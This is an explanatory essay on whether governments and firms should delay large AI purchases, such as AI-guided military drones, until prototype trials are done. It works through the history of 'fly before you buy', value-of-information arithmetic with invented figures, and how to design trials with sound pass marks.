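# Making large AI purchases and deployments wait for prototype trials

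## The choice between committing now, waiting, and committing in stages

Governments, armies and companies that want artificial intelligence (AI) in large quantities often have to decide before the product is finished. For example, a manufacturer might offer a defence ministry 5,000 drones that use AI to find their targets. The manufacturer has built only a few prototypes, and no factory yet produces the version soldiers would get. The ministry has seen one good flight. Its budget lapses at the end of the year and a neighbouring state is arming, so it has to decide how much to commit, and when.

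The ministry can commit now and sign for all 5,000 drones. It can wait, which means paying for a trial (a planned test whose result is meant to inform the decision) and ordering nothing until the result is in. Or it can commit in stages. It might start with a tranche (a portion of the larger order) of perhaps 200 drones. A gate would follow, meaning that the next stage may begin only if the drones meet stated conditions. The contract might include an option, which is a right without a duty to buy more later on terms that both sides fix now. Or it might be a framework agreement, which sets the terms of later orders without obliging the ministry to place any.

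A health service that wants AI to read its scans can commit now, wait, or commit in stages, and so can a company about to hand its customer service to a new model. The choice is difficult in both cases because of the scale of the commitment. A commitment is large-scale when undoing it would lose the buyer much of what it has spent, or would leave people without a system they have come to depend on.

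### What counts as a trial

Suppliers have plenty of evidence to offer, and much of it resembles a trial without being one.

| Evidence | Who runs it | Conditions | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The developer or an outside laboratory | A fixed set of test problems | How the software ranks on those problems |
| Developer's demonstration | The developer | Whatever the developer picks | That the system can work at least once |
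| Prototype trial | The buyer, or testers the buyer trusts | Agreed beforehand, with failure a real possibility | Whether the prototype has earned the next order |
| Operational test (a kind of trial) | Testers acting for the user, with ordinary users at the controls | Close to real use | Whether the system works for the people who will have it |
| Pilot | The organisation that will use the system | Real use with real consequences, on a small scale | What the system does to actual work |

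The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes two American exercises, neither of which could have settled whether to order a fleet. In a contest called AlphaDogfight, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated duels. That result is close to a benchmark score, and it didn't show what the agent would do in a real aircraft with real sensors. In a 2020 demonstration, the Air Force let an algorithm direct the sensors and navigation systems of a U-2 spy plane on a training flight while the pilot kept control of the aircraft.

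Engineering tests also differ from operational ones, as *Dangerous Testing Plan for the F-15EX*, a commentary from the American advocacy group POGO, explains. Engineering test pilots work for the developer and look for departures from the specification so that engineers can fix them. Operational testers work for the people who will fight with the aircraft and check whether it is useful in combat, regardless of the specification. POGO wants the two kept apart. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommends bringing them closer together, with testers involved early and users giving their views throughout. The two positions are closer than they look, provided that one independent test of the finished version is still required before the big order.

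Even a good trial result is not yet qualification, the formal proof that a system meets the safety, function and performance requirements for service.

### "Fly before you buy"

The slogan comes from the Pentagon of about 1970, and above all from David Packard, co-founder of the electronics firm Hewlett-Packard and deputy secretary of defense from January 1969 to December 1971. He inherited a method called Total Package Procurement, under which a single contract covered both the development of a weapon and its production. Officials made bidders price both at the start because a firm that has won the development contract faces little competition for the production contract. But the bidders were pricing designs that existed only on paper. *The Laird-Packard Way* (Fredrickson 2020) recounts how Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, had to tell Congress of $16.2 billion in cost overruns on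 34 major weapon systems.

Packard blamed over-complex designs, poor management and concurrency, which means producing or deploying a system while it is still being developed and tested. When a fault turned up after production had started, factories and their crews sat idle while engineers took the problem back to the laboratory. In testimony to Congress in September 1971, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *David Packard pitches prototyping* (2018), he said he wanted to find out "if things work-not just if they look good on paper". In speech notes from the same year, reproduced in Agilent History Center's *1971* (2011), he called this the "good old fashioned approach".

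From May 1969 a council in the secretary's office reviewed each major programme before it entered full-scale development and again before production. Packard called these reviews checkpoints, but a programme had to pass each one to proceed. New contracts did not promise production, and they released money for the next phase only once the contractor had reached the previous technical milestone. In July 1971 Packard made the practice standing policy with Directive 5000.1, which covered programmes with development costs above $50 million or production costs above $200 million. Under the directive, the services had to commit resources progressively, as confidence in the outcome rose.

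In March 1971 testimony, which Acquisition Talk's *Packard's fly-before-you-buy principle* (2020) quotes, Packard described two versions of the fly-before-you-buy rule to suit different budgets. For a new ground-attack aircraft, two firms would each build development models, and the Air Force would fly and compare them before choosing a producer. That contest produced the A-10. A contest for the B-1 bomber would have cost too much, so one contractor would build three prototypes, and the Pentagon would test them before deciding on production. The cheaper version can show whether the aircraft works, but it leaves the buyer with a single supplier whatever the tests show.

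Packard also distinguished between two kinds of prototype. An early prototype shows that a design is feasible and useful, and should come before full-scale development. A later engineering prototype shows that the builders have solved the production problems, and Packard wanted one before any substantial production order. A reader of Acquisition Talk commented that a prototype unlike the final system may help a buyer choose between design families, but that a buyer who places an order based on it has not tested the system he is buying.

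Packard's prototype contests took years to produce results. He asked Congress for $67.5 million for twelve prototype projects and got $12 million for two. One was a contest for a light fighter. The aircraft that became the F-16 won it in January 1975, and the loser was developed into the Navy's F/A-18. Fredrickson credits Packard's contests with four aircraft and concludes that procurement has to go slower at first to go faster later. He writes as an admirer, and four successes cannot show what the same money would have bought under another rule. But they are evidence against the fear that a buyer who waits for working hardware ends up with nothing.

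Few of the reforms lasted. Fredrickson attributes this to incentives rather than bad faith. Packard said concurrency came from the services' anxiety to get a weapon into operation. George Brown, the general in charge of Air Force development programmes, responded to calls for cost control by saying that "time is money". A programme already in production is also harder to cancel, which benefits everyone who works on it. Contractors, too, had learned to tell buyers what they wanted to hear. Packard described visiting a plant that was a year behind schedule, where the manager admitted that the firm had known it would be late when it signed the contract, and that it would have lost the contract if it had given an honest date.

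The B-1 bomber shows how far practice drifted from testing before production. President Carter cancelled it, and President Reagan revived it as the B-1B. In August 1988, the Congressional Budget Office's *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* reported that many people blamed the B-1B's problems on concurrency (producing a weapon while still developing it), while others still defended the practice despite its risks.

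Defenders of concurrency had a stronger case than the slogan suggests. CNA, an American research organisation, reviewed the question for the Navy and found few articles on whether concurrency raises costs, and those were inconclusive. The famous failures also involved very complex aircraft and badly drawn contracts, so it is hard to say how much of the damage concurrency caused by itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems* (1990), testimony from the end of the Cold War, held that the Pentagon could now wait for better knowledge because the security environment had changed. By the same reasoning, the case for waiting weakens if the threat returns.

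### What makes a commitment hard to undo

A commitment keeps getting harder to reverse after the contract is signed. Suppose the ministry orders its 5,000 drones and then finds that they lose their targets in fog. The money it has already paid is gone whatever it does next, so that spending is no reason in itself to carry on. But the other things it has tied up in the order make it more expensive to back out.

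The supplier has built a production line and hired people to run it, and some members of parliament now defend those jobs. The army has retrained its operators on one control system and has probably let older skills lapse. Spare parts, data formats and repairs all come from one firm. The rival bidders have moved their engineers to other work, so the alternative that the ministry turned down may no longer exist. Packard was particularly worried about losing alternatives in this way. Fredrickson reports that Packard wanted the losing design teams kept together so that they could compete for the next aircraft. Fredrickson also argues that once competition has gone, the buyer has no other option when a contractor fails to deliver.

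Buying in stages protects the buyer only to the extent that the first order leaves a second supplier, or the old way of doing the job, available until the trial result is in. Suppose a ministry plans to buy 5,000 drones and orders 200 first. If that order obliges the supplier to build the whole factory, and the ministry dismisses the other bidders on the same day, it has in effect committed to all 5,000.

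### Why trial results age faster with AI

Most of this experience comes from aircraft and other hardware. The National Academies counted 80 Air Force projects that included AI as of April 2021, 74 funded with research money and six with procurement money. Two years later, its committee knew of no modern AI capability that the Air Force had bought through its standard process for major purchases, except possibly in secret programmes. The committee warned that testing methods developed over seventy years of flight do not carry over directly to AI, because AI learns from data, changes, and gives probabilistic answers.

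The first difficulty is that the software changes after the trial. An aircraft changes little in the months after its trial, but a developer may retrain an AI system on new data or replace its underlying model while keeping the product's name. The trial result applies only to the version tested. A buyer can freeze that version, but then forgoes later repairs and improvements.

Performance also depends on the setting. The National Academies point out that engineers can prove a route-planning algorithm correct, whereas a neural network that detects targets has a different structure and different weaknesses. It may do well in the desert where its developers gathered their images but badly in a snowy town or against an enemy who has studied how to fool it. The committee adds that when a person and an AI system share a task, small mismatches between them are hard to foresee or simulate. That is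 a strong reason for including ordinary users in the trial.

Software is also cheap and quick to copy. Aircraft leave the factory over years, so some faults come to light while only a few aircraft have them. A developer can send a new model to every user in a day, along with any faults it has. Fast copying also helps the buyer, because software can be withdrawn just as quickly if the old system is still available. The ministry's drones fall in between, since their guidance software can be copied this way but their airframes have to be built in a factory.

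Finally, a model may be out of date before a long trial ends. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major American defence programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years in 2019. Developers of leading AI models, by contrast, release successors within months, so a two-year trial could end after the supplier has stopped selling the model being tested.

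Packard faced an earlier form of this problem. As the head of an electronics firm, he knew that a plane's electronics improved far faster than its airframe, and Fredrickson describes how Packard refused designs that permanently tied the two together. A buyer of AI-guided drones can also keep them separate, with one contract and one long trial for the airframe, and another contract for the software with a short trial that testers repeat at every major change. Each trial result then needs an expiry date, or at least a list of the changes that void it.

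### The two worries

One worry is buying something at scale that does not work. GAO's 1990 testimony pointed to advanced weapons that went into production before critical tests and then did not perform as the Pentagon had intended. Its 2025 report adds that programmes often start from unrealistic plans, including optimistic guesses about how the tests will go. On this view, the test reveals a delay that the plan had already caused. In support, POGO cites a 2015 GAO review which found that fewer than one case in ten involved a significant dispute over operational testing, and that only a few of those disputes had much effect on cost or schedule. That is useful evidence against the complaint that testers hold everything up, although it does not show how long undisputed tests take.

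Waiting can also do harm by delaying a system that works. A soldier under attack or a patient with an undetected tumour may die because the system arrives too late. Officials tend to give this loss less weight than a visible failure because it is harder to see. The National Academies say that how much testing is enough depends partly on urgency and lost opportunities, and that caution should guide the Air Force without unduly constraining it. They also say that users will judge an AI system against what they had before, which is the right comparison. A drone that misses one target in five may still be worth having if the present weapon misses two in five.

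In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the government now calls its defence department, made fast adoption of AI official policy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists three department memoranda dated 9 January and a speech three days later by the secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth said in the speech that the department would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his memo to commanders: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by how fast the forces adopt a technology,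 not by how reliably it performs.

Hegseth is right that delay is a risk, and a department that counts only its failed purchases will wait too long. But his sentence gives one answer for every system, when the comparison between waiting and buying now varies from system to system, and measuring adoption speed doesn't show whether a drone is any good. A buyer needs to know how much deciding after the trial, rather than before it, would improve the expected outcome, which economists call the value of information. Waiting is worthwhile when that value exceeds the expected loss from delay plus the cost of the trial. A ministry with 5,000 drones on offer can usually put at least rough numbers on all three.

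## Calculating whether a trial is worth the delay

Suppose the drone order costs 500 million (all figures in this example are invented). If the drones work, they are worth 900 million to the ministry over their service life, a gain of 400 million. If they don't, they are worth nothing and the ministry loses its 500 million. After one good flight, the ministry's advisers put the chance that the drones work at 0.6.

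Committing now is then worth 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 500 = 40, so a ministry that had to buy today or never should buy, though the expected gain is small.

But the ministry can also pay 20 for a trial. In the simplest case the trial is perfect, so working drones always pass and useless ones always fail. The ministry orders only after a pass, which means it can no longer lose the 500. It does lose time. Let D be the cost of delay, the part of the 900 that the ministry forgoes if working drones arrive after the trial instead of now. Waiting is worth

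0.6 × (400 − D) − 20 = 220 − 0.6D

and this is more than 40 as long as D is under 300.

Converting D into time helps. If the 900 came in evenly over nine years, and the drones had to retire on a fixed date, the ministry would lose 100 for each year of delay, so it could wait up to three years for a perfect answer. Real losses from delay are rarely so even. A rival's progress can raise D, and in wartime D includes deaths.

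The ministry gains from waiting only when the trial stops it from placing a bad order. This happens in four cases out of ten and saves 500 each time, so the value of information is 200 on average. The ministry has to weigh that against the trial's cost of 20 and an expected delay loss of 0.6D.

Now suppose the ministry knew for certain that the drones would be worth 540, the average of the two outcomes above (0.6 × 900). Committing now would still be worth 40, but the ministry would learn nothing from a trial. An official who enters only the average in a spreadsheet gets 40 in both cases and cannot see that a trial is worthwhile when the value is uncertain.

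### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Economists first worked this out for decisions about developing natural land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that uncertainty about environmental damage lowers the net benefit of development in some important cases. Leaving a forest standing lets the landowner decide again next year, while clearing it can't be undone. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It proves that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

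Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it has the form

E[max{…}] − max{E[…]}

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true, and max means taking the better of the available actions. In the first term the decision maker learns the truth and then picks the better action. In the second the decision maker has to pick one action for all cases. With no delay cost, a ministry that learns the truth gains 400 in six cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages 240. A ministry that chooses blind gets the better of 40 (buy) and 0 (don't buy). The difference is 200, the same value of information as before. The first term can never be smaller than the second, because someone who learns the truth is free to ignore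 it.

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms deciding when to build factories. They compared an opportunity to invest with an option to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option and can no longer wait for news. According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual of cost-benefit analysis, they counted this lost option as part of the cost of the investment. On that view, the drones' full cost to the ministry includes the lost option as well as the 500 on the invoice.

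*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value differ, although Fisher had argued that they are the same. Anyone who presents either number to a minister should know which one it is. With D = 100 and the 20 for the trial left out, a ministry that waits and learns the truth expects 0.6 × 300 = 180. If it waits and learns nothing, it buys nothing and gets 0, because a late blind purchase would lose money. The quasi-option value is the difference, 180. The Dixit–Pindyck value also subtracts the 40 that the ministry could have had by committing now, which leaves 140.

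The two numbers have different decision rules. The ministry should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive. To use quasi-option value, it has to add the value of buying later without learning anything (zero here) and wait only if the total exceeds the value of committing now. If D rises to 350, the quasi-option value is still positive, at 30, but committing now is worth 40, so the ministry should commit. The Dixit–Pindyck value is then zero.

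Confusion on this point led to a dispute in the 1980s, after the economist A. Myrick Freeman claimed that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's original warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which the decision maker then weighs against its costs in the usual way. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly concluded that a firm should invest only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

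Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without being taught to. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in a laboratory study for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will take a less irreversible position today. The subjects were not officials with a budget about to lapse, who may behave differently.

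### A trial that makes mistakes

No real trial is perfect. Suppose this one passes 90% of the systems that work and 20% of those that don't. The ministry now ends up in one of four situations.

| What is true of the drones | Trial result | Probability | What the ministry gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work | Pass | 0.54 | 400 − D |
| They work | Fail | 0.06 | 0 (it turns down a good system) |
| They don't work | Pass | 0.08 | −500 |
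| They don't work | Fail | 0.32 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 0.54 × (400 − D) − 0.08 × 500 − 20, or 156 − 0.54D, which is better than committing now if D is under about 215. With a benefit of 100 a year, the longest delay worth accepting drops from three years to a little over two.

The mistakes cost the ministry 64 on average, with 40 from useless drones that pass and 24 from good drones that fail. This lowers the value of information from 200 to 136, which is the most the ministry should pay for this trial even if it caused no delay. Fisher and Hanemann state the general rule that information is not worth buying if it costs more than its expected value.

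### What a first tranche has to do

As a middle course, the ministry could order 10% of the drones now, run the same trial, and order the rest only if the drones pass. The first 10% is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4. The remaining 90% is worth 0.9 × (176 − 0.54D), and the trial still costs 20, so the total is 142.4 − 0.486D.

That is never the best choice, whatever D is. The plan is worth one tenth of the value of committing now plus nine tenths of the value of waiting, minus a further 2 because the ministry pays for a whole trial to protect only nine tenths of an order. A weighted average of two values can't exceed the larger one, even before subtracting the 2. Fisher and Hanemann point out the same thing about the Arrow–Fisher model, where benefits rise in a straight line with the amount of land developed, so the best first step is to develop all of it or none. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and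 the concept of option value*, cautions that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when the decision maker can choose any level of development between none and all.

A tranche is worth including only if it changes something, for example by saving time. If the supplier has a small order to fill, it can keep its production line open and its workers employed, and then start on the main order as soon as the drones pass. Suppose this halves the delay loss on the remaining 90%. The staged plan is then worth 142.4 − 0.243D, and it is the best choice for any D between about 46 and 421.

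| Choice | D = 0 | D = 100 | D = 200 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait for a trial that makes mistakes | 156 | 102 | 48 | −6 |
| Order 10% now, no time saved | 142 | 94 | 45 | −3 |
| Order 10% now, delay loss halved | 142 | 118 | 94 | 70 |

This wide range is probably the best argument for staged buying. But it assumes that the ministry will stop if the drones fail, even with the production line open and jobs at stake. If the ministry would order the rest whatever the trial showed, it would pay for a trial and accept a delay without being able to use what it learned. The staged plan would then be worth only 20 − 0.27D, which is always less than committing now.

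Unlike prototypes, a tranche can also show the ministry whether the production line can build the drones to standard and, once a few hundred are in service, how soldiers use and repair them. Suppose that testing drones from the tranche, instead of prototypes, raises the pass rate for good systems to 95% and cuts it for bad ones to 5%. The staged plan is then worth 180.2 − 0.513D, even if it saves no time. That beats waiting for the prototype trial at every D, and it beats committing now if D is under about 273. But if the first production drones take an extra year to arrive, D is larger and much of the advantage may disappear.

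Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, meaning that the decision maker can get the information only by going ahead with some of the project. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil worth extracting. They agree that dependent learning strengthens the case for some early development, but they ask whether going ahead is the only way to find out, and how much of it is needed. They thought separate research could usually supply the answer in environmental disputes. A ministry buying drones should ask the same questions of a supplier who says that only a large first order will prove the system. If the army could learn as much from 50 drones as from 500, the need to learn is no reason to buy the other 450 early.

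### When waiting is wrong

Sometimes the ministry could easily undo the purchase. Suppose the supplier agrees to refund 450 of the 500 if the drones don't work. Committing now is then worth 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 50 = 220. Waiting for a perfect trial is worth 220 − 0.6D, so any delay makes waiting worse than committing now. Waiting for the less accurate trial is worth 192 − 0.54D, which is worse even when D is zero. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the general point that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of an investment that can be reversed.

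A hospital that rents scan-reading software by the month can start using it and cancel if the results are poor, provided that its radiologists still read scans too. Once the hospital has let its radiologists go, it can't easily stop relying on the software, even though it can still cancel the contract.

A trial is also pointless if no possible result would change the decision, because the value of information is then zero. Suppose the ministry were already 95% sure that the drones worked. After a failed trial, it should still put the chance at about 70%, since this trial fails one good system in ten. The order would then be worth about 130 before any delay, so the ministry would buy anyway. If it instead thought the chance was only 10%, a pass would raise that to a third, and the ministry still wouldn't buy because the order would lose 200 on average.

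The trial may also be unable to settle the doubt. A ministry worried about how an enemy will adapt to the drones over five years, for example, will learn little about that from a month on a test range. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. Officials who propose a trial should be able to say beforehand which results would make them buy and which would make them refuse.

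Lastly, the product may be obsolete before a long trial is over. That is a good reason to skip the trial, but it may also be a reason not to buy. If the ministry's drones were worth 100 a year for only three years, committing now would yield 0.6 × 300 − 500, a loss of 320. Buying a short-lived system without a trial makes sense when it is cheap enough to pay for itself quickly.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds a model of this problem for companies adopting AI. The company can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait and see what the next generation of models can do. (Tewari's pilot earns nothing from real use, so it is closer to a trial in the sense used here.) If the company deploys now, the effective quality of its system in the second period is

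m₀ + ρ(M − m₀)

where m₀ is the quality of today's best models, M is that of the next generation, and ρ is the share of the improvement that the installed system can absorb without a costly rebuild. When ρ is 1, the company can swap in the new model and lose nothing. When ρ is 0, it is stuck with what it bought.

In the model, faster progress makes AI more valuable, but it can make full deployment today less attractive than waiting, because the company would lock itself out of more improvement. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, AI models are expected to become 80% better. If a deployed system can absorb 20% of that improvement (ρ = 0.2), a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098, in arbitrary units. If it can absorb 80% (ρ = 0.8), deploying is worth 0.358 and the other two values don't change. By Tewari's formula, deploying becomes worth more than the pilot at a ρ of about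 0.48, so in this case the company should deploy at once if its system can absorb roughly half or more of the improvement.

In this model, the pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs. It adds value by building skills that remain useful after the AI model being tried is replaced. A company might learn whether it can lawfully and reliably get the data, which cases need human judgement, or how to measure the quality of the output. It would learn none of this from a polished demonstration of one AI model. So a buyer who expects the product to be out of date within a year can still gain from a short trial, if the trial mainly tests the buyer's own readiness.

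Tewari's numbers, like the ministry's, are invented. The paper contains no data from companies, and its author works for a firm that invests in AI. The model also assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. The paper does establish that the speed of technological change can't settle the timing on its own, and that somebody also has to find out how easily the system takes upgrades.

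### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows that the chance is 0.6. The advisers picked that number after seeing one good flight. The next table shows whether the decision changes when the chance does, with D fixed at 100, using the trial that makes mistakes and the tranche that halves the delay loss.

| Chance that the drones work | Commit now | Wait | Order 10% now, delay loss halved | Best choice |
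|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −230 | −9 | −21 | Buy nothing, skip the trial |
| 0.4 | −140 | 28 | 25 | Wait |
| 0.5 | −50 | 65 | 72 | Tranche |
| 0.6 | 40 | 102 | 118 | Tranche |
| 0.7 | 130 | 139 | 164 | Tranche |
| 0.8 | 220 | 176 | 211 | Commit now |
| 0.9 | 310 | 213 | 257 | Commit now |

Two advisers who put the probability at 0.5 and 0.7 disagree a good deal about the drones, but they should recommend the same thing. The tranche is best for any probability between about 0.43 and 0.78. If no such tranche is on offer, waiting is best between about 0.32 and 0.72. The ministry only needs to know whether the probability falls inside the range, which advisers can agree on much more easily than an exact figure.

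The table also shows how much the ministry loses if it guesses the chance wrong. If it orders the tranche when the true chance is 0.8, it gives up 9 compared with committing now. If it commits now when the true chance is 0.5, it gives up 122. When advisers can't agree which chance is closer to the truth, the tranche is the safer choice. That would change if delay caused much larger losses, so the ministry should vary D in the same way.

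The benefit is also a guess. If working drones were worth 1,200 instead of 900, committing now would be worth 220, and waiting for the imperfect trial would be better only if D were under about 181, or 15% of the benefit, compared with 24% before. So the trial should be shorter when a working system would be more valuable.

Some people would rather do without probabilities. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* assumes total uncertainty and a decision maker who picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The paper reports results similar to those of the standard theory, though with important differences in size. This rule isn't much help to the ministry. The worst outcome is a loss of 500 if it commits now, a loss of 20 if it runs a perfect trial, and zero if it buys nothing, so the rule selects buying nothing, however promising the drones are. That could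 change only if the ministry counted the harm of going without the drones, which somebody would also have to guess. The OECD chapter makes the more useful point that waiting may reveal something about the probabilities even when nobody knows them.

There is little evidence on how much all this matters in practice, and most of it comes from environmental policy. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents' price for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. Neither study is strong evidence about drones, but the Costa Rican result suggests that a ministry should work hard to get the 900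 right before it refines the theory of options.

The trial's error rates are guesses too, but the ministry has some control over them. If it could cut the share of bad systems that pass from 20% to 10%, waiting would be worth another 20, as much as the whole trial costs.

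## Designing a trial whose result can decide

In the earlier calculation, the ministry's trial passed 90% of the systems that work and 20% of those that don't. Real error rates depend on the trial's design, most of which the ministry has to finish before the first drone takes off.

### Start from the decision

Before the trial, officials should write down the decision it is for. In a drone purchase, "Do we order 5,000 of this version at this price?" is a better question than "How good are the drones?", which any result would answer. They should also write down the pass mark and what they will do after a pass, a fail or a near miss. If they leave this until the results are in, people will look for a pass mark that gives the answer they want.

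The pass mark should depend on how well the army's current weapon performs. Suppose that weapon hits its target 25% of the time. A drone that does no better has no extra value to the ministry. If the supplier promises a 50% hit rate, the trial must be able to distinguish 50% from 25%.

The US Army set itself a much looser question in July 2026 with Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. It involved about 10,000 people and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The Army said it expected the outcomes to inform its purchases directly, according to the DVIDS press release *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The main item was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), software that combines data from a whole division into one picture of the battlefield.

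Senior leaders called the event a success on the day it ended and said they expected to send parts of NGC2 to more units, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). Two weeks later, the Army's evaluators were still working on the results. The leaders had some grounds for their view. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared picture had helped his troops aim fire and move faster. According to GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, he also called NGC2 functional but not optimised. That description may be fair, but nobody could use it to decide whether the next division should get the system.

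The exercise also left the Army's new augmented-reality headsets in doubt. ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a senior defence official as saying that the headsets had shown defects and that the Army was unsure about continuing with them. An Army spokesperson said the programme was on schedule. Three companies hold contracts worth over $100 million each to make the headsets. If the Army had listed beforehand which defects would stop the programme, the two officials could have checked the list to settle whether it should continue.

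### How many flights are enough

Suppose the ministry wants at least 90% of its drones to take off and reach the target area. A drone that is exactly 90% reliable completes n flights in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 flights and 4.7% for 29. So 29 successes without a failure show at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence, meaning that a drone no better than 90% would pass at most one such trial in 20. A drone that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the advisers thought this was before the trial.

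This trial is hard on good drones.

| Flights | Failures allowed | A 90% reliable drone passes | A 95% reliable drone passes | A 99% reliable drone passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

A drone that is 95% reliable is better than the ministry requires, but it would fail the 29-flight trial more than three times in four. It would pass more often in a longer trial that allows one or two failures. Showing 99% reliability would take 299 flights without a failure, so the ministry should first ask whether the job needs 99%.

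For hit rates, the chance of exactly k hits in n shots is

C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the true hit rate and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k shots hit. Adding up the terms for 9 or more hits in 20 shots gives 4.1% when p is 25%. For 8 or more it is 10.2%. So the ministry needs 9 hits in 20 to show, with 95% confidence, that the drones beat 25%. But a drone that really does hit half the time scores fewer than 9 in a quarter of such trials.

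A trial can pass a bad system (a false pass) or fail a good one (a false fail). With the number of shots fixed, the ministry can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. The next table includes both errors in the earlier calculation, with a 0.6 chance that the drones work, a delay cost of 100 and a trial cost of 20. Working drones hit 50% of the time and useless ones 25%.

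| Hits needed in 20 shots | False pass | False fail | Value of waiting for this trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 6% | 107 |
| 8 | 10% | 13% | 116 |
| 9 | 4% | 25% | 107 |
| 10 | 1% | 41% | 83 |

The best mark here is 8, although it falls short of 95% confidence. The 95% figure is a convention among statisticians and doesn't reflect how much the buyer would lose from either mistake. If a bad drone might kill the ministry's own soldiers, the loss from a false pass would be far greater than the 500 in this example, and the mark should be higher.

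More shots reduce both errors. With 40 shots and a mark of 15, false passes fall to 5% and false fails to 4%. That is worth another 26 to the ministry, not counting the cost of the extra shots and any extra delay.

A cheaper way is to plan a second round for near misses. Suppose the ministry decides beforehand that 8 or more hits is a pass, 5 or fewer is a fail, and 6 or 7 leads to another 20 shots, with 15 hits in all 40 needed to pass. False fails drop from 13% to 4%, while false passes rise only from 10% to 12%. The ministry would have to pay for the second round in about 18% of cases. If the supplier could instead retake the whole trial after every fail, a useless drone would pass 28% of the time with three attempts and a pass mark of 8.

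All these figures assume that each shot is independent of the others. If one crew fires 20 shots on one calm afternoon, the shots share light, wind and operators, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction divides the number of shots by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of shots in each batch and r is the correlation within a batch. With a correlation of 0.3, five shots on each of four days give the ministry about as much information as nine independent shots. It would learn more by spreading the same 20 shots over more days, crews and drones.

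The ministry also can't get a separate answer for every condition from one small trial. If five of the 20 shots take place in fog and all five hit, the ministry can say with 95% confidence only that the hit rate in fog is above 55%. Requiring 29 perfect flights in each of four conditions would take 116 flights, and a drone that was 99% reliable in every condition would pass only 31% of the time. So the ministry should pick one or two conditions in which failure would make the drone not worth buying, give each its own pass mark, and test the others together under one overall mark.

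### Ordinary users and realistic conditions

Fort Irwin came close to an operational test, and it exposed faults that earlier tests had not.

A test in hot air alone may miss a fault that appears only with strong sun and a long search. Anduril, an American defence start-up, had tested its drone in heat and cold before it flew at Fort Irwin, ifeng reports. There, in temperatures close to 43°C, the drone overheated and had to land. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew it, told DefenseScoop that it heated up while hovering in search of targets, so he had to keep it moving. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures.

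Other equipment had problems too. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not charge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. Drones lost their signal behind ridges, a problem the Army had met before. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) reports that a lost network connection made a guided munition miss its target in the 2020 exercise. But some equipment kept working. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who commanded the scouts, said a water-cooled drone worked day and night. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* adds that a Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it.

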